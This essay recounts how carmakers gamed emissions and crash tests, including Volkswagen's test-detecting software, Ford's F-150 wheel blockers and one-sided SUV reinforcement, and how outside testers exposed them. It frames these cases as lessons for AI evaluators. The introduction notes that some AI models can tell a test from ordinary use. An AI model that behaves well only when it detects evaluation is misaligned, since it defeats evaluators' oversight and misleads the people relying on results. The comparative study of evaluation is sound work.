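# Independent testers who exposed the gaming of vehicle tests, and what they suggest for AI evaluators

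## How official vehicle tests work and how carmakers gamed them

Before a new car model goes on sale, its maker must show that it meets legal pollution limits and safety standards, mostly by putting sample vehicles through tests with a written procedure. This approval process is called type approval in Europe and, for emissions, certification in the United States. An official test is one that a vehicle must pass before sale, or that a government uses to rate it. Test gaming means getting a better result in an official test without a matching improvement in ordinary use. The real-world gap is the difference between a vehicle's official result and its result in ordinary use.

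Carmakers have gamed tests for decades, and several times testers who worked for neither the manufacturer nor a government exposed them. These testers included an insurers' crash laboratory, university engineers, consumer magazines and a company that sells test data. Their counterparts today are AI evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test an AI system or check the developer's claims about it. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty, because some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

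### How a car gets its official result

The emissions test takes place in a laboratory, where the car runs in place on a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer. A driver follows a fixed speed pattern, the driving cycle, while instruments collect and analyse the exhaust. The American cycle, FTP-75, imitates a city commute. It covers about 11 miles at an average of 21 miles an hour, with a cold start and a restart after a ten-minute pause. Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until it began to phase in a replacement in 2017. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017), the final report of a European Parliament inquiry, describes the NEDC as four repeats of a gentle urban pattern followed by one faster stretch. The car started cold, at 20 to 30 °C, and finished in about twenty minutes. Regulators last updated the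 cycle in 1997.

The tests use narrow conditions so that every vehicle faces the same ones. Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014) point out in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* that laboratories can't compare vehicles directly otherwise. As a result, the tests leave out the effects of hills, hard acceleration, air conditioning and weather.

In the European system that the inquiry examined, a carmaker could apply to any of 28 national authorities for an approval that was valid throughout the EU. It usually also chose the technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, and paid fees to both. The test often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory while the technical service observed. Some technical services also sold the same carmakers advice on emission tests. The authorities and technical services denied that these arrangements harmed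 their independence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. However, a technical service that ran extra tests on its own initiative would have had to pay for them and might have put its relationship with the carmaker at risk.

American carmakers also run most certification tests themselves, on vehicles they supply, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of them in its own laboratory. The funding is less direct than in Europe. Manufacturers pay fees to the EPA, which passes them to the Treasury, and Congress then decides the agency's budget. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, the two systems also differed in how they checked cars after approval. US authorities test cars from the production line and borrow others from private owners to see whether their emissions stay low after years of driving. In Europe, most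 such checks took place in the carmakers' laboratories and repeated the NEDC, and some countries had tested no cars in use.

For US government crash ratings, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, buys new cars much as a customer would and pays contract laboratories to crash them. One test drives the car head-on into a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour. Others hit it from the side with a moving barrier or send it sideways into a pole. Readings from instrumented dummies are used to rate the car from one to five stars. The rating is separate from permission to sell, since American carmakers certify for themselves that a model meets federal safety standards. Because the agency buys the cars itself, a maker has little chance to supply a specially prepared one, but its engineers know the test speeds, barriers and dummies in advance.

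### Four kinds of gaming

Most of the emissions cases concern diesel cars and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the airways and help to form ozone. An engine produces more NOx when combustion is hot, and fuel-efficient combustion tends to be hot. Engineers can feed some exhaust back into the engine to lower the temperature, hold the NOx in a ceramic trap, or convert it to nitrogen and water with ammonia from a urea solution. Each method adds expense or inconvenience for the maker or the owner. Cleaning the trap uses extra fuel, the urea tank needs refilling, and recirculated exhaust can leave soot in the engine. A carmaker that ran these controls at full strength only in the laboratory could meet the limit and still sell a car that was cheaper to build and less trouble to own.

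Gaming takes four forms:

- **Designing to the test** means improving only what the test measures, which may be legal. Some carmakers, for instance, reinforced only the side of the car that an insurers' crash test struck.
- **Exploiting allowances** means using freedoms in the procedure to lower the result. The NEDC permitted any starting temperature from 20 to 30 °C, and a laboratory that chose the warm end got thinner engine oil and a better fuel figure.
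- **A defeat device** is hardware or software that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. Volkswagen's software, which recognised the laboratory test, is the best-known example.
- **Falsified data** are results that someone altered, or that come from a specially prepared vehicle. Mitsubishi Motors admitted in 2016 that it had given the Japanese authorities false figures for the rolling and air resistance of small cars, which flattered their fuel economy.

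In practice, it is hard to distinguish designing a car to pass the test from using a defeat device. European law defines a defeat device as any part of the design that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other parameter and reduces emission control in conditions drivers can reasonably expect. The law bans such devices but makes exceptions, chiefly to protect the engine from damage. Some carmakers switched off emission controls when the outside air fell below 17 °C, slightly below the official test's temperature range. Others reduced them about twenty minutes after the engine started, roughly when the test would end. Nearly all carmakers told the inquiry that they relied on the exceptions.

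The experts who appeared before the inquiry accepted part of that defence, since very cold air can clog an exhaust recirculation valve. But traps and catalysts work in any weather once the exhaust is warm enough, and some competitors kept their controls running across a much wider range of temperatures. Engine protection is therefore a poor explanation for a cut-off at 17 °C. When the inquiry ended, the courts had not yet decided which of these strategies broke the law.

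A fixed, public test encourages gaming because engineers who know the speeds and temperatures of a driving cycle, or the angle at which a barrier will strike, can spend money on performance under those conditions and save it elsewhere. Loose tolerances also let carmakers prepare the test vehicle in ways that improve its results. A defeat device works only if the car can detect that it is being tested. A dynamometer run is easy to detect because the speed follows a known pattern while the steering wheel stays still. A manufacturer can falsify results without any of this, as long as it supplies the vehicle or the numbers.

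Repeating the official test rarely exposes most of this, because a car with a defeat device will pass again. A tester who changes the conditions can show a gap between the car's results in the official test and outside it. But the tester can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether the cause is a weak test, lawful tuning or an illegal device, and in Europe that ambiguity mattered a great deal.

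### What European officials had already measured

Engineers measure exhaust outside the laboratory with a portable emissions measurement system, or PEMS, a set of gas analysers that travels with the car. It draws exhaust from the tailpipe and records pollutants second by second. Early versions were bulky and suited only to trucks. By 2017 the Commission put the average extra uncertainty of PEMS, compared with a laboratory, at just under 19 percent. That much uncertainty makes it hard to judge a car close to the limit but hardly matters for one emitting several times the limit.

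The Commission's own scientists were studying emissions in real driving long before the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The Commission asked its Joint Research Centre (JRC) to do this work in August 2005, and by December 2007 Rubino, Bonnel and colleagues had delivered a report on the use of PEMS, *Mobile Measurement of Pollutant Emissions and Fuel Consumption of Road Vehicles* (2007). The JRC then tested twelve vehicles, six of them diesels, and published the results in early 2011. The diesels' NOx emissions on the road averaged two to four times the legal limit and reached as much as fourteen times the limit over single stretches of a trip.

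A second JRC publication, *Will Euro 6 reduce the NOx emissions of new diesel cars?* (2012), covered seven diesels. One was built for the coming Euro 6 standard, which cut the NOx limit from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. That car emitted 210 milligrams per kilometre on the road, well over its limit but much less than the older cars' average of more than 700. Together, the seven cars exceeded their standards by 260 percent, give or take 130.

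The early studies had small samples, and Franco and colleagues at the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation thought they were inconclusive about how widespread the problem was. In 2014 they pooled PEMS data on fifteen modern diesels and found average NOx emissions of about seven times the Euro 6 limit. The best car met the limit, and the worst emitted 25 times the limit. Much of the NOx came in bursts of a few seconds during ordinary events such as climbing a hill or pulling away from a standstill, so aggressive driving could not account for it. The spread between cars is more telling, because one diesel met the limit on the road, which showed that the technology existed and that the others were dirty for some other reason. The European Parliament's inquiry later concluded that the reason was economic.

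### Why little followed

The European Parliament set up its committee of inquiry in December 2015, after the EPA had accused Volkswagen. The committee heard 64 witnesses and obtained thousands of pages of documents. It had a stake in the outcome, since Parliament had itself agreed in 2007 to new emission limits that kept the old test. But much of what Gieseke and Gerbrandy report rests on minutes and e-mails. It shows that officials had known of the gap between test and road emissions since at least 2004 or 2005, so ignorance cannot explain why it persisted.

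Almost everyone in the field attributed the gap between test and road emissions to an outdated driving cycle and to engines that makers had tuned for it. Hardly anyone suspected defeat devices, even though US authorities had found them in cars in 1995 and in trucks in 1998. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC 2011 and 2013 studies on methodologies to measure light-duty vehicle emissions*, a statement from 2015, still gives an innocent explanation: engines calibrated less carefully outside the test, along with rental cars with unknown maintenance histories and changing weather and traffic. Maintenance, weather and traffic cannot explain much, because petrol cars in the same studies faced similar uncertainties and their emissions were generally under control.

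Commission staff saw stronger hints. On 30 April 2012, a JRC e-mail described a diesel car that met emissions limits only between 20 and 30 °C, the exact temperature range of the official test. An official in the industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". The exchange led to no action, and the department's director-general and one of its directors at the time later testified that nobody had told them about the e-mail. A JRC report published in 2013 raised the possibility of defeat strategies, also without effect.

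The Commission held that member states were responsible for looking for defeat devices. The member states ran only the NEDC for type approval, and several of their authorities said they had no method for finding such a device. The committee rejected the Commission's argument that it had lacked clear evidence, because "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought". American law, by contrast, let the EPA require Volkswagen to justify how its emission controls behaved, and that demand led to the company's admission. European carmakers did not have to disclose their emission control strategies for passenger cars until April 2016.

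The Commission responded to the gap by developing an on-road test for future cars. Participants at a workshop in November 2010 expected the method to be ready by the end of 2012. Member states approved the first part in May 2015, and the test applied to new models from September 2017. Even then, the rules let a car emit 2.1 times the NOx limit on the road, a multiple due to fall later to 1.5.

Some member states and carmakers attributed the delay to technical difficulty, and two former commissioners pointed to the time it takes to build consensus in the EU. The committee thought these explanations insufficient and also blamed industry pressure and a wish to spare carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis. Considerable evidence supports this view. The JRC had judged PEMS robust enough by November 2010, but people from the car industry made up more than half of the working group and repeatedly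 reopened questions the group had settled. Several governments also held up the vote on the first part of the rules.

The EU has since replaced the NEDC with the WLTP, a more realistic laboratory cycle used alongside the road test. *Independence and transparency of EU expert bodies in the automobile sector* (Szegedi, 2024) still calls the reforms relatively weak. National authorities now check cars in use separately from approving them, and the JRC has larger laboratories, but the member states keep most of the power.

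Three factors help to explain why some outside testers succeeded where these officials did not: who paid for the test, how the tester got access to the vehicle or the data, and why others believed the result. The JRC had public money and needed no carmaker's permission, because it rented most of its cars. Experts accepted its measurements. But it had set out to judge a test method, and it described its studies as "not technical controls". Its reports identified the cars only by letter. The JRC named the models in 2015, after the scandal had broken, and four of the fifteen were Volkswagens.

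## The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety: reinforcements fitted only where the test hit

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit that crashes new cars and rates how well they protect the people inside. Its tests have no legal force, but carmakers design with them in mind because buyers look up the ratings, which IIHS publishes by model. The Joint Research Centre did not publish its emissions results by model. In 2015 IIHS found that Ford had strengthened only the version of a pickup that IIHS would normally have tested. A year later it found small SUVs that were much stronger on the side its barrier struck than on the other.

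### Insurers' money

Three insurance associations that represented 80 percent of the American car insurance market founded IIHS in 1959. At first it supported other organisations' road safety work. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became an independent research organisation a decade later under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. It opened its crash laboratory in Virginia in 1992 and began issuing crash ratings in 1995.

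Insurers still fund IIHS. More than 100 are members, according to IIHS's *Membership* page, and together they write 94 percent of the liability premiums for private cars in the United States. Each contributes to the annual budget in proportion to the premiums it collects. In 2023 IIHS had revenue of $36.3 million and spent $34.1 million, according to Intellispect, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax filings. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurance claims by car model, had revenue of $5.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Highway Loss Data Institute*.

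Insurers pay when a customer is hurt or a car needs repair, so safer cars mean fewer and smaller claims. They benefit no matter which company makes the safer car, and a bad rating for one carmaker costs them nothing. IIHS therefore has little financial reason to be lenient with a manufacturer.

The arrangement, which some people want to copy for AI, has a weakness because insurers that contribute nothing also benefit from safer cars. IIHS gives its members some benefits that outsiders don't get, including claims data from most of the market and software that determines a car's model and features from its identification number. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2029, IIHS made keeping its current members the main aim of its membership work.

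### Where the cars and the data come from

For the crash tests it runs itself, IIHS buys cars from dealers as an ordinary customer would. A carmaker that asks for a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the car, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. Buying from dealers keeps out specially prepared cars, as it does in the government's crash ratings. But when a model comes in several body styles, a carmaker can easily predict which one IIHS will test, because it is normally the best seller.

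IIHS also bases some ratings on tests that carmakers run. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) required the manufacturer to crash a vehicle representative of normal production and submit video, photographs, the full readings from the dummies and measurements of how far the structure had moved into the cabin. IIHS decided which tests to accept based on the manufacturer's record. An established carmaker could submit its own driver-side small overlap test for the redesign of a model that IIHS had already rated, but not for an entirely new model.

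These submissions let IIHS publish ratings soon after a new design goes on sale. But IIHS loses the protection of buying the vehicle from a dealer, because the manufacturer picks the vehicle and produces the numbers. The video and sensor records make falsification harder. IIHS destroyed the detailed data once it had settled a rating, though, so its own files would be of little help if doubts arose later.

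### A crash that misses the main structure

IIHS introduced the small overlap front test in 2012. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, with the barrier overlapping 25 percent of the car's width on the driver's side, much as if the car's front corner had hit a tree or an oncoming car. The barrier misses the structures that absorb most of the energy in a frontal crash, which are concentrated in the middle half of the front end. The force instead goes into the front wheel and suspension and can push the wheel back into the footwell.

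Engineers rate the result good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on the damage to the cabin, the readings from a dummy the size of an average man, and how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement.

When the test began, about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one. By 2015 a vehicle needed at least an acceptable result to win IIHS's Top Safety Pick award, and carmakers altered their vehicles to get it. Porsche, for example, added 110 pounds to its Cayenne SUV specifically for this test, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles.

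### The Ford F-150

The 2015 F-150, a new version of the best-selling vehicle in the United States, was the first mass-market vehicle with an all-aluminium body. Ford sold it with a choice of three cabs: a crew cab with four full doors, an extended cab with two small rear doors, and a two-door regular cab. The federal road-safety agency tested all three and gave each five stars for front and side protection. IIHS planned to test only the crew cab, which did well in a small overlap crash test in April 2015.

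IIHS would have stopped there if the trade magazine Automotive News (2015) had not noticed a difference between the trucks. The crew cab had steel bars, in assemblies about a foot long, on the frame in front of and behind both front wheels, while the other two cabs had none. In a crash at the front corner, the bars absorb energy and push the wheel away from the cabin, so engineers call them wheel blockers. As spare parts they cost about $50 to $58.

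The magazine told IIHS, which postponed its report and crashed an extended cab on 11 June. IIHS (2015) published both results at the end of July. The crew cab kept its cabin intact and earned a good rating. The extended cab's cabin collapsed around the driver dummy, and the truck earned a marginal rating, the second lowest. Its pedals and the front of the footwell moved 10 to 13 inches towards the dummy, and the steering column moved nearly 8 inches. The dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the instrument panel. IIHS also photographed the crew cab from below, with red and yellow paint marking the added steel that the extended cab lacked.

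This result was consistent with the government's five-star rating because the government's frontal test spreads the impact across the truck's whole width, and the agency had no equivalent of the small overlap test.

Ford used the IIHS data to argue, in a statement to Autoblog (2015), that the two cabs offered "similar occupant protection levels". That fits the dummy's head and chest readings, which were good in both trucks, but not the collapse of the cabin. Russ Rader, an IIHS spokesman, warned in Claims Journal's *New Aluminum Ford F-150 Crash Test Reveals Serious Injury Risk* that a real person could suffer serious head injuries in such a crash, even though the dummy recorded no high forces.

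Ford attacked IIHS's figures on repair costs more directly. IIHS had also found, in two crashes at 10 miles an hour, that the aluminium truck cost 26 percent more to repair than its steel predecessor. Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, called this a "crash stunt" and cited more than 300 actual repairs, which had cost $869 less on average than repairs to the old truck. Hundreds of real repairs are arguably better evidence than two staged collisions, although Ford's figures came from a company that certifies body shops and works with carmakers. Insurers, for their part, have a direct interest in cheap repairs.

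Nair said the bars were missing because IIHS had introduced the test in the middle of the truck's development, and Ford dealt first with the crew cab, which made up 83 percent of sales. This explanation has some merit, since work on the most popular version protects the most people. But IIHS had begun briefing carmakers about the test in 2009, and the most popular version was also the one that IIHS would crash. A Ford spokeswoman had been franker in May 2015, when she told Automotive News that Ford designed the structure to meet regulations and "achieve public domain ratings". When the magazine asked what those were, she said she meant crash testing.

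For the 2016 model year, Ford added wheel blockers to the extended cab and reinforced its door-hinge pillars and the sills below the doors. The truck then earned a good rating, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 Tops Latest Pickup Truck Crash Tests*. Ford spent thousands of hours of engineering on the truck's safety features, according to WardsAuto's *Aluminum F-150 Garners More Safety Kudos* (2016), so the price of the blockers probably understates the work. Ford also put similar parts on the regular cab, which IIHS had not yet crash-tested when The Truth About Cars' *Ford F-150 SuperCab Earns 'Top Safety Pick' One Year After Crashgate* (2016) appeared. Ford had no plans to recall the 2015 trucks that lacked the blockers.

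In 2016, IIHS looked for the same pattern in rival pickups by testing two body styles of each. Both versions of the Ram earned marginal ratings. The crew cabs from General Motors and Toyota were also rated marginal, but their extended cabs earned the higher rating of acceptable. Crew cabs were the most common type of pickup, so one would expect them to have done better than the extended cabs if those two companies had strengthened only the version that IIHS was most likely to test.

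### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

Ford put bars at both front wheels of the F-150 crew cab, although IIHS only ever struck the driver's side. Joe Nolan, who ran the IIHS crash laboratory, saw this as a sign of a genuine attempt to improve safety. But Mays (2015), in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, reported that IIHS engineers kept finding cars from other carmakers with extra structure on the driver's side alone. Mays asked every major carmaker whether it had done this. Toyota declined to answer because the information was proprietary, and General Motors, Nissan and Ford did not respond. Honda and Hyundai said they gave both front seats equivalent protection.

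Mueller and Nolan (2016) tested such claims in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* by crashing seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings in the same way on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed at a good level. The table gives the results that IIHS published in *Small overlap gap* (2016), along with what engineers saw when they removed the bumper covers and other outer parts.

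| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Visible structure | Passenger side compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Symmetrical | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Structure almost identical, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Symmetrical | Substantially more intrusion |
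| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Asymmetrical | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Symmetrical | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Asymmetrical | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

The RAV4 and the Rogue, which looked asymmetrical, had the most intrusion, but the Forester and the CX-5 showed that a symmetrical appearance didn't guarantee equal protection on both sides. Becky Mueller, the lead author, had found in earlier research that carmakers often strengthened the cabin with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness, which an engineer can't see. IIHS thought it likely that Subaru and Mazda had done this on the driver's side only.

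Some of the differences may have innocent explanations. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals can also brace the driver's footwell, and crash results vary somewhat from one test to the next. IIHS accepted that normal variation could account for the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but such variation is a poor explanation for 10 or 13 extra inches of intrusion.

Another comparison suggests that carmakers were responding to the test. IIHS ran its older moderate overlap test, in which the barrier covers 40 percent of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. This did not surprise Mueller, because carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the moderate overlap test on that side. Only IIHS ran a small overlap test, and normally only on the left. The RAV4's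 right side was therefore strong in the kind of crash that testers ran on both sides, but weak in the kind they ran only on the left. Two vehicles are a small sample, but incentives explain this pattern better than engineering does.

Lack of time only partly excuses reinforcing just one side of a car. A carmaker improving an existing model may find it quicker to reinforce one side and leave the other until the next redesign. But Mays lists the Encore, CR-V, CX-5 and RAV4 among the models whose structure carmakers had changed partway through a generation to improve their scores, and the Encore and CR-V held up about equally well on both sides.

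### Whether this was gaming

Whether the carmakers gamed the test depends on whether their cars also became safer in ordinary use, and there is evidence that the cars did become safer on the driver's side. Eric Teoh, the head of statistics at IIHS, and colleagues compared the ratings with driver deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. IIHS reported in *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) that drivers of vehicles with a good rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The reduction was 11 percent for an acceptable rating and 5 percent for a marginal one.

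The researchers counted deaths per frontal crash in police reports and adjusted for vehicle type and weight and driver demographics. Federal data do not identify small overlap crashes, so they had to include every kind of frontal crash, which probably made the effect look smaller. But a redesign that earns a better rating may also bring other safety improvements, and the adjustments would not remove their effect. IIHS was also assessing its own ratings. The result is still good evidence that the reinforcements did more than improve a score, though it covers only drivers.

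Front passengers benefited less than drivers from the ratings, partly because of IIHS itself. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. Every car in a crash has a driver, but often no front passenger. Rader called the one-sided fix a short-term "Band-Aid approach" and said IIHS expected equal protection on both sides once a carmaker designed a new model from scratch.

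A company that reinforced one side of an old model had therefore done what IIHS recommended, so it was designing to the test rather than cheating. But a buyer who saw a good rating could not easily know that it might not apply to the front passenger seat. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

The word "gaming" fits the F-150 somewhat better. Crew cab buyers got real protection on both sides, but extended cab buyers got none of it and could easily assume that the truck's award covered them. Zuby told Automotive News that consumers sometimes assume this, although IIHS always identifies the version it tested. Even so, Ford broke no rule and hid nothing from a regulator.

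In both cases the carmakers had designed their vehicles around IIHS's own test, so IIHS was fixing its ratings more than exposing a failure of government. Its funders had reason to support this, because ratings do little to reduce claims if they don't identify weak vehicles. IIHS also had the money to crash more vehicles and could buy them without anyone's permission. But because it tested only one version of each model, it missed the problem with the F-150 until a magazine pointed it out.

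### Random sides and second crashes

IIHS already had a simple way to discourage one-sided reinforcement in its roof strength test, in which a machine pressed a metal plate down on one side of the roof. From the first version of the procedure in November 2009, IIHS chose the side at random for most vehicles. If the roof looked asymmetrical, engineers picked the side they expected to be weaker. IIHS's *Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022) still had the same rule, and was the last version before IIHS dropped the test because nearly every vehicle was doing well. Under this rule, a carmaker that strengthened only one side would run a considerable risk of a bad rating.

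In the small overlap test, the same rule would have tested the RAV4 and the Rogue on their weak side, because their asymmetry was visible. The Forester and the CX-5 would have had an even chance of being tested on their stronger side. Rader told Mays that IIHS was considering choosing the side at random, but in 2017 it began to rate the passenger's side separately instead. That requires two crashes for each model, but the results no longer depend on which side is chosen. Since 2024 IIHS has given each model a single rating, the lower of the two, as IIHS's *2026 Ford F-150* explains.

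Carmakers adapted, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. Toyota, for example, said it had strengthened both sides of the cars built on its new platform, starting with the 2016 Prius, according to *IIHS Reports Poorer Protection for Passengers in Small Overlap Test* (2016).

Untested versions are a harder problem. Nolan said having to crash-test every combination of cab, cargo box and engine would be a "Pandora's box" for IIHS. Choosing the version at random would put pressure on carmakers without adding crash tests, but many ratings would apply to trucks that few people buy.

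IIHS also does not run every passenger-side crash itself. Under its 2024 rules, a manufacturer with no record at IIHS could submit its own data only for this test, and only if the car had already earned a good driver-side rating in an IIHS crash. IIHS was therefore most willing to accept manufacturers' data for the side that some of them had neglected.

IIHS revised these rules in August 2025, and it also accepts carmakers' data in its newest evaluation, a whiplash test from December 2025. Its *Test protocols and technical information* includes forms on which carmakers can submit results from physical tests and computer simulations. A simulation is further removed than a physical test from the car that a customer buys. However, the whiplash test makes narrow tuning harder by using two impact severities, 16 and 24 kilometres an hour. In January 2026 IIHS announced in its *News releases* that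 only four of the first 18 small SUVs had earned a good rating.

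## The West Virginia University study of diesel cars on the road, 2012 to 2014

In the spring of 2013, engineers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California carrying exhaust analysers. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted many times more nitrogen oxides than American law allowed, although both had comfortably passed the official test in a state laboratory. Regulators followed up the result, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could detect when a car was being tested. The study cost its sponsor about $70,000, roughly a five-hundredth of what IIHS spent in 2023.

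The sponsor hoped to find clean cars, and nobody involved was looking for fraud. When the first readings came in, the engineers suspected that their own equipment was faulty.

### A sponsor that hoped for clean diesels

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the study, is a small nonprofit that supplies regulators around the world with data and analysis. Charitable foundations provide most of its money, so unlike Europe's technical services, it did not depend on fees from carmakers. Fortune (2015) named two ICCT staff members, Peter Mock and John German, as the people behind the finding. German had previously worked for the EPA and Honda.

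By 2012 the Joint Research Centre and others had shown that diesels sold in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT expected diesels sold in the United States to be cleaner. The American limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre was about half the coming Euro 6 limit, and John German thought American regulators had more legal authority and expertise than any others. If carmakers could satisfy those regulators, the ICCT could tell European lawmakers that clean diesels were practical. "We thought the vehicles would be clean," German recalled in University of Michigan LSA's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*.

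The engineers also favored diesel. In *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) described themselves as "diesel guys" and insisted, even after the scandal, that clean diesel technology was real. This makes their result easier to believe. Volkswagen could have accused an anti-diesel group of choosing cars and routes to get a bad result, but the ICCT published a finding that undercut the argument it had hoped to make.

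The ICCT issued its request on 7 November 2012. The university heard about it eight days later from representatives of Horiba, a maker of portable emissions instruments, and sent in a proposal on 22 November. The ICCT wanted three cars with European diesel engines that met the American standard, two using urea to clean their exhaust and one using a NOx trap.

The university proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and the ICCT awarded about $69,387. A PEMS cost around $250,000, according to WVU Magazine, so the award would have covered just over a quarter of that. The ICCT could get a study at that price only from a laboratory that already had the equipment and knew how to use it.

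### Expertise from an earlier cheating case

The university's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions, founded in 1989, mostly tested engines for trucks and locomotives. It had learned to measure exhaust on the road because of cases in the late 1990s in which US authorities found that six makers of heavy diesel engines used software that switched to a more economical but dirtier mode outside the laboratory. The companies said they had misunderstood the regulators. The settlement cost them $1 billion and also required them to pay for research into real-world pollution.

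As part of that work, the university built a measuring system that could survive the shocks and vibration of a moving truck. WVU Today, the university's news service, calls it the world's first mobile system for testing diesel emissions. The system contributed to new on-road rules for trucks and to the PEMS that companies later sold, so the penalty for the earlier cheating helped create the tools later used to expose Volkswagen. Three of the five people who ran the study of diesel cars, Gregory Thompson, Daniel Carder and Hemanth Kappanna, had worked on the truck cases.

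Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) point out in their final report on the study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, that American truck engines had to meet emission limits on the road but cars did not. Official checks on used cars, like those on new ones, took place on the rollers of a chassis dynamometer, so a car that could detect the rollers when new could still do so at 50,000 miles.

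The study attracted the engineers because few people had published road data on diesel cars in the United States. One of them, Arvind Thiruvengadam, recalled in MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* (2015) how happy the team was to be "the first guys to test diesel cars on the road", though European officials had done so years earlier.

### Why the tests moved to California

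The university had planned to drive between Florida, Washington and its home town of Morgantown. It would accept almost any diesel car that was not brand new and had done fewer than 120,000 miles. But few Americans drove diesel cars, and rental agencies in the East rarely stocked them. California had more diesel cars, and the team already had other projects there.

The engineers rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5 from two agencies and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. The plan had also included a Mercedes-Benz, but the rental agency sold it before the road tests began, and German said that no other agency in the state had one. So it was partly by chance that two of the three cars were Volkswagens.

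Comparing the Jetta and the Passat would also show how well each of the two kinds of NOx control worked. Volkswagen was the only carmaker that used both, and it combined them with the same 2.0-litre engine. The Jetta had a NOx trap, while the Passat used urea. The BMW also used urea, but with a larger 3.0-litre engine.

The team needed no carmaker's permission for this, and no carmaker had a chance to prepare a car. A borrowed car may be faulty, so before accepting each one, the engineers checked its computer for fault codes. They found none. The cars had been driven between about 4,700 and 15,200 miles, enough to break in a new catalyst but too little to wear one out.

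The move also brought the team close to the laboratory in El Monte, near Los Angeles, where the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, certifies vehicles. CARB tested the Jetta and the Passat there on the American FTP-75 cycle, the European NEDC and the US06, a faster American cycle with harder acceleration. The engineers could then see how the same two cars performed under official conditions and compare their portable instruments with the laboratory's. Carder later told WVU Magazine that the story might have ended differently if the team had found its cars on the East Coast.

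### Five routes and a drive to Seattle

The team tested the cars from March to May 2013. One route followed the highway for 70 kilometres between Ontario, a city east of Los Angeles, and downtown Los Angeles. Another climbed about 1,000 metres from Ontario towards Mount Baldy and came back down the same road. The other three were city routes of 21 to 27 kilometres in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco.

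The Los Angeles city route is especially useful because, with small changes, it follows the streets that engineers had used decades earlier to develop the American driving cycle. Carmakers would have found it harder to argue that this route had little in common with the official test, as they reasonably could about a mountain road. Traffic had slowed since the cycle was developed, however, and the two Volkswagens averaged 24 kilometres an hour on the route, compared with 34 on the FTP-75.

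The engineers made 25 runs over the five routes. They drove most routes at least twice in each car and alternated drivers to keep one person's habits from skewing the results. But they never drove the Jetta in San Francisco or the BMW in San Diego, and they drove some routes only once in a given car. They started every run with a warm engine.

The analysers ran on a petrol generator, because taking electricity from the car would have made its engine work harder. The equipment and two people added a little over 300 kilograms to each Volkswagen. The BMW carried 533 kilograms because it needed a second generator and heavier instruments for measuring soot.

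The team also took the Passat on a much longer trip, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, to see how its emission controls behaved over many hours on the highway. The car covered 3,968 kilometres in about 39 hours of driving. The gas analysers worked for only 59 percent of that distance because moisture condensed inside them on cold nights and it rained during part of the return trip.

### Checking the portable instruments

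A carmaker that disliked the results could easily have blamed the instruments, so before and after each route the engineers fed the analysers gases of known concentration and corrected for any drift. In a more demanding check at El Monte, they connected the PEMS to the Passat while it ran on CARB's rollers, so that the portable and laboratory instruments measured the same exhaust at the same time.

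On the FTP-75, CARB's instruments gave 0.018 grams of NOx per kilometre and the PEMS 0.015. On the NEDC, the figures were 0.037 and 0.035. The PEMS missed the peaks of some short bursts of NOx when the car accelerated, so it made the Passat look slightly cleaner than it was. The laboratory difference of at most 0.003 grams per kilometre was too small to explain the road results, where the Passat's lowest average on any of the five routes was 0.344.

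The carbon dioxide readings are further evidence that the road measurements were sound. Engineers calculate the grams of each gas a car emits by multiplying the gas's concentration by the exhaust flow, so a faulty flow meter would distort carbon dioxide as well as NOx. The PEMS came within 4 percent of the laboratory on carbon dioxide, and the Volkswagens emitted similar amounts of it on the road and on the rollers.

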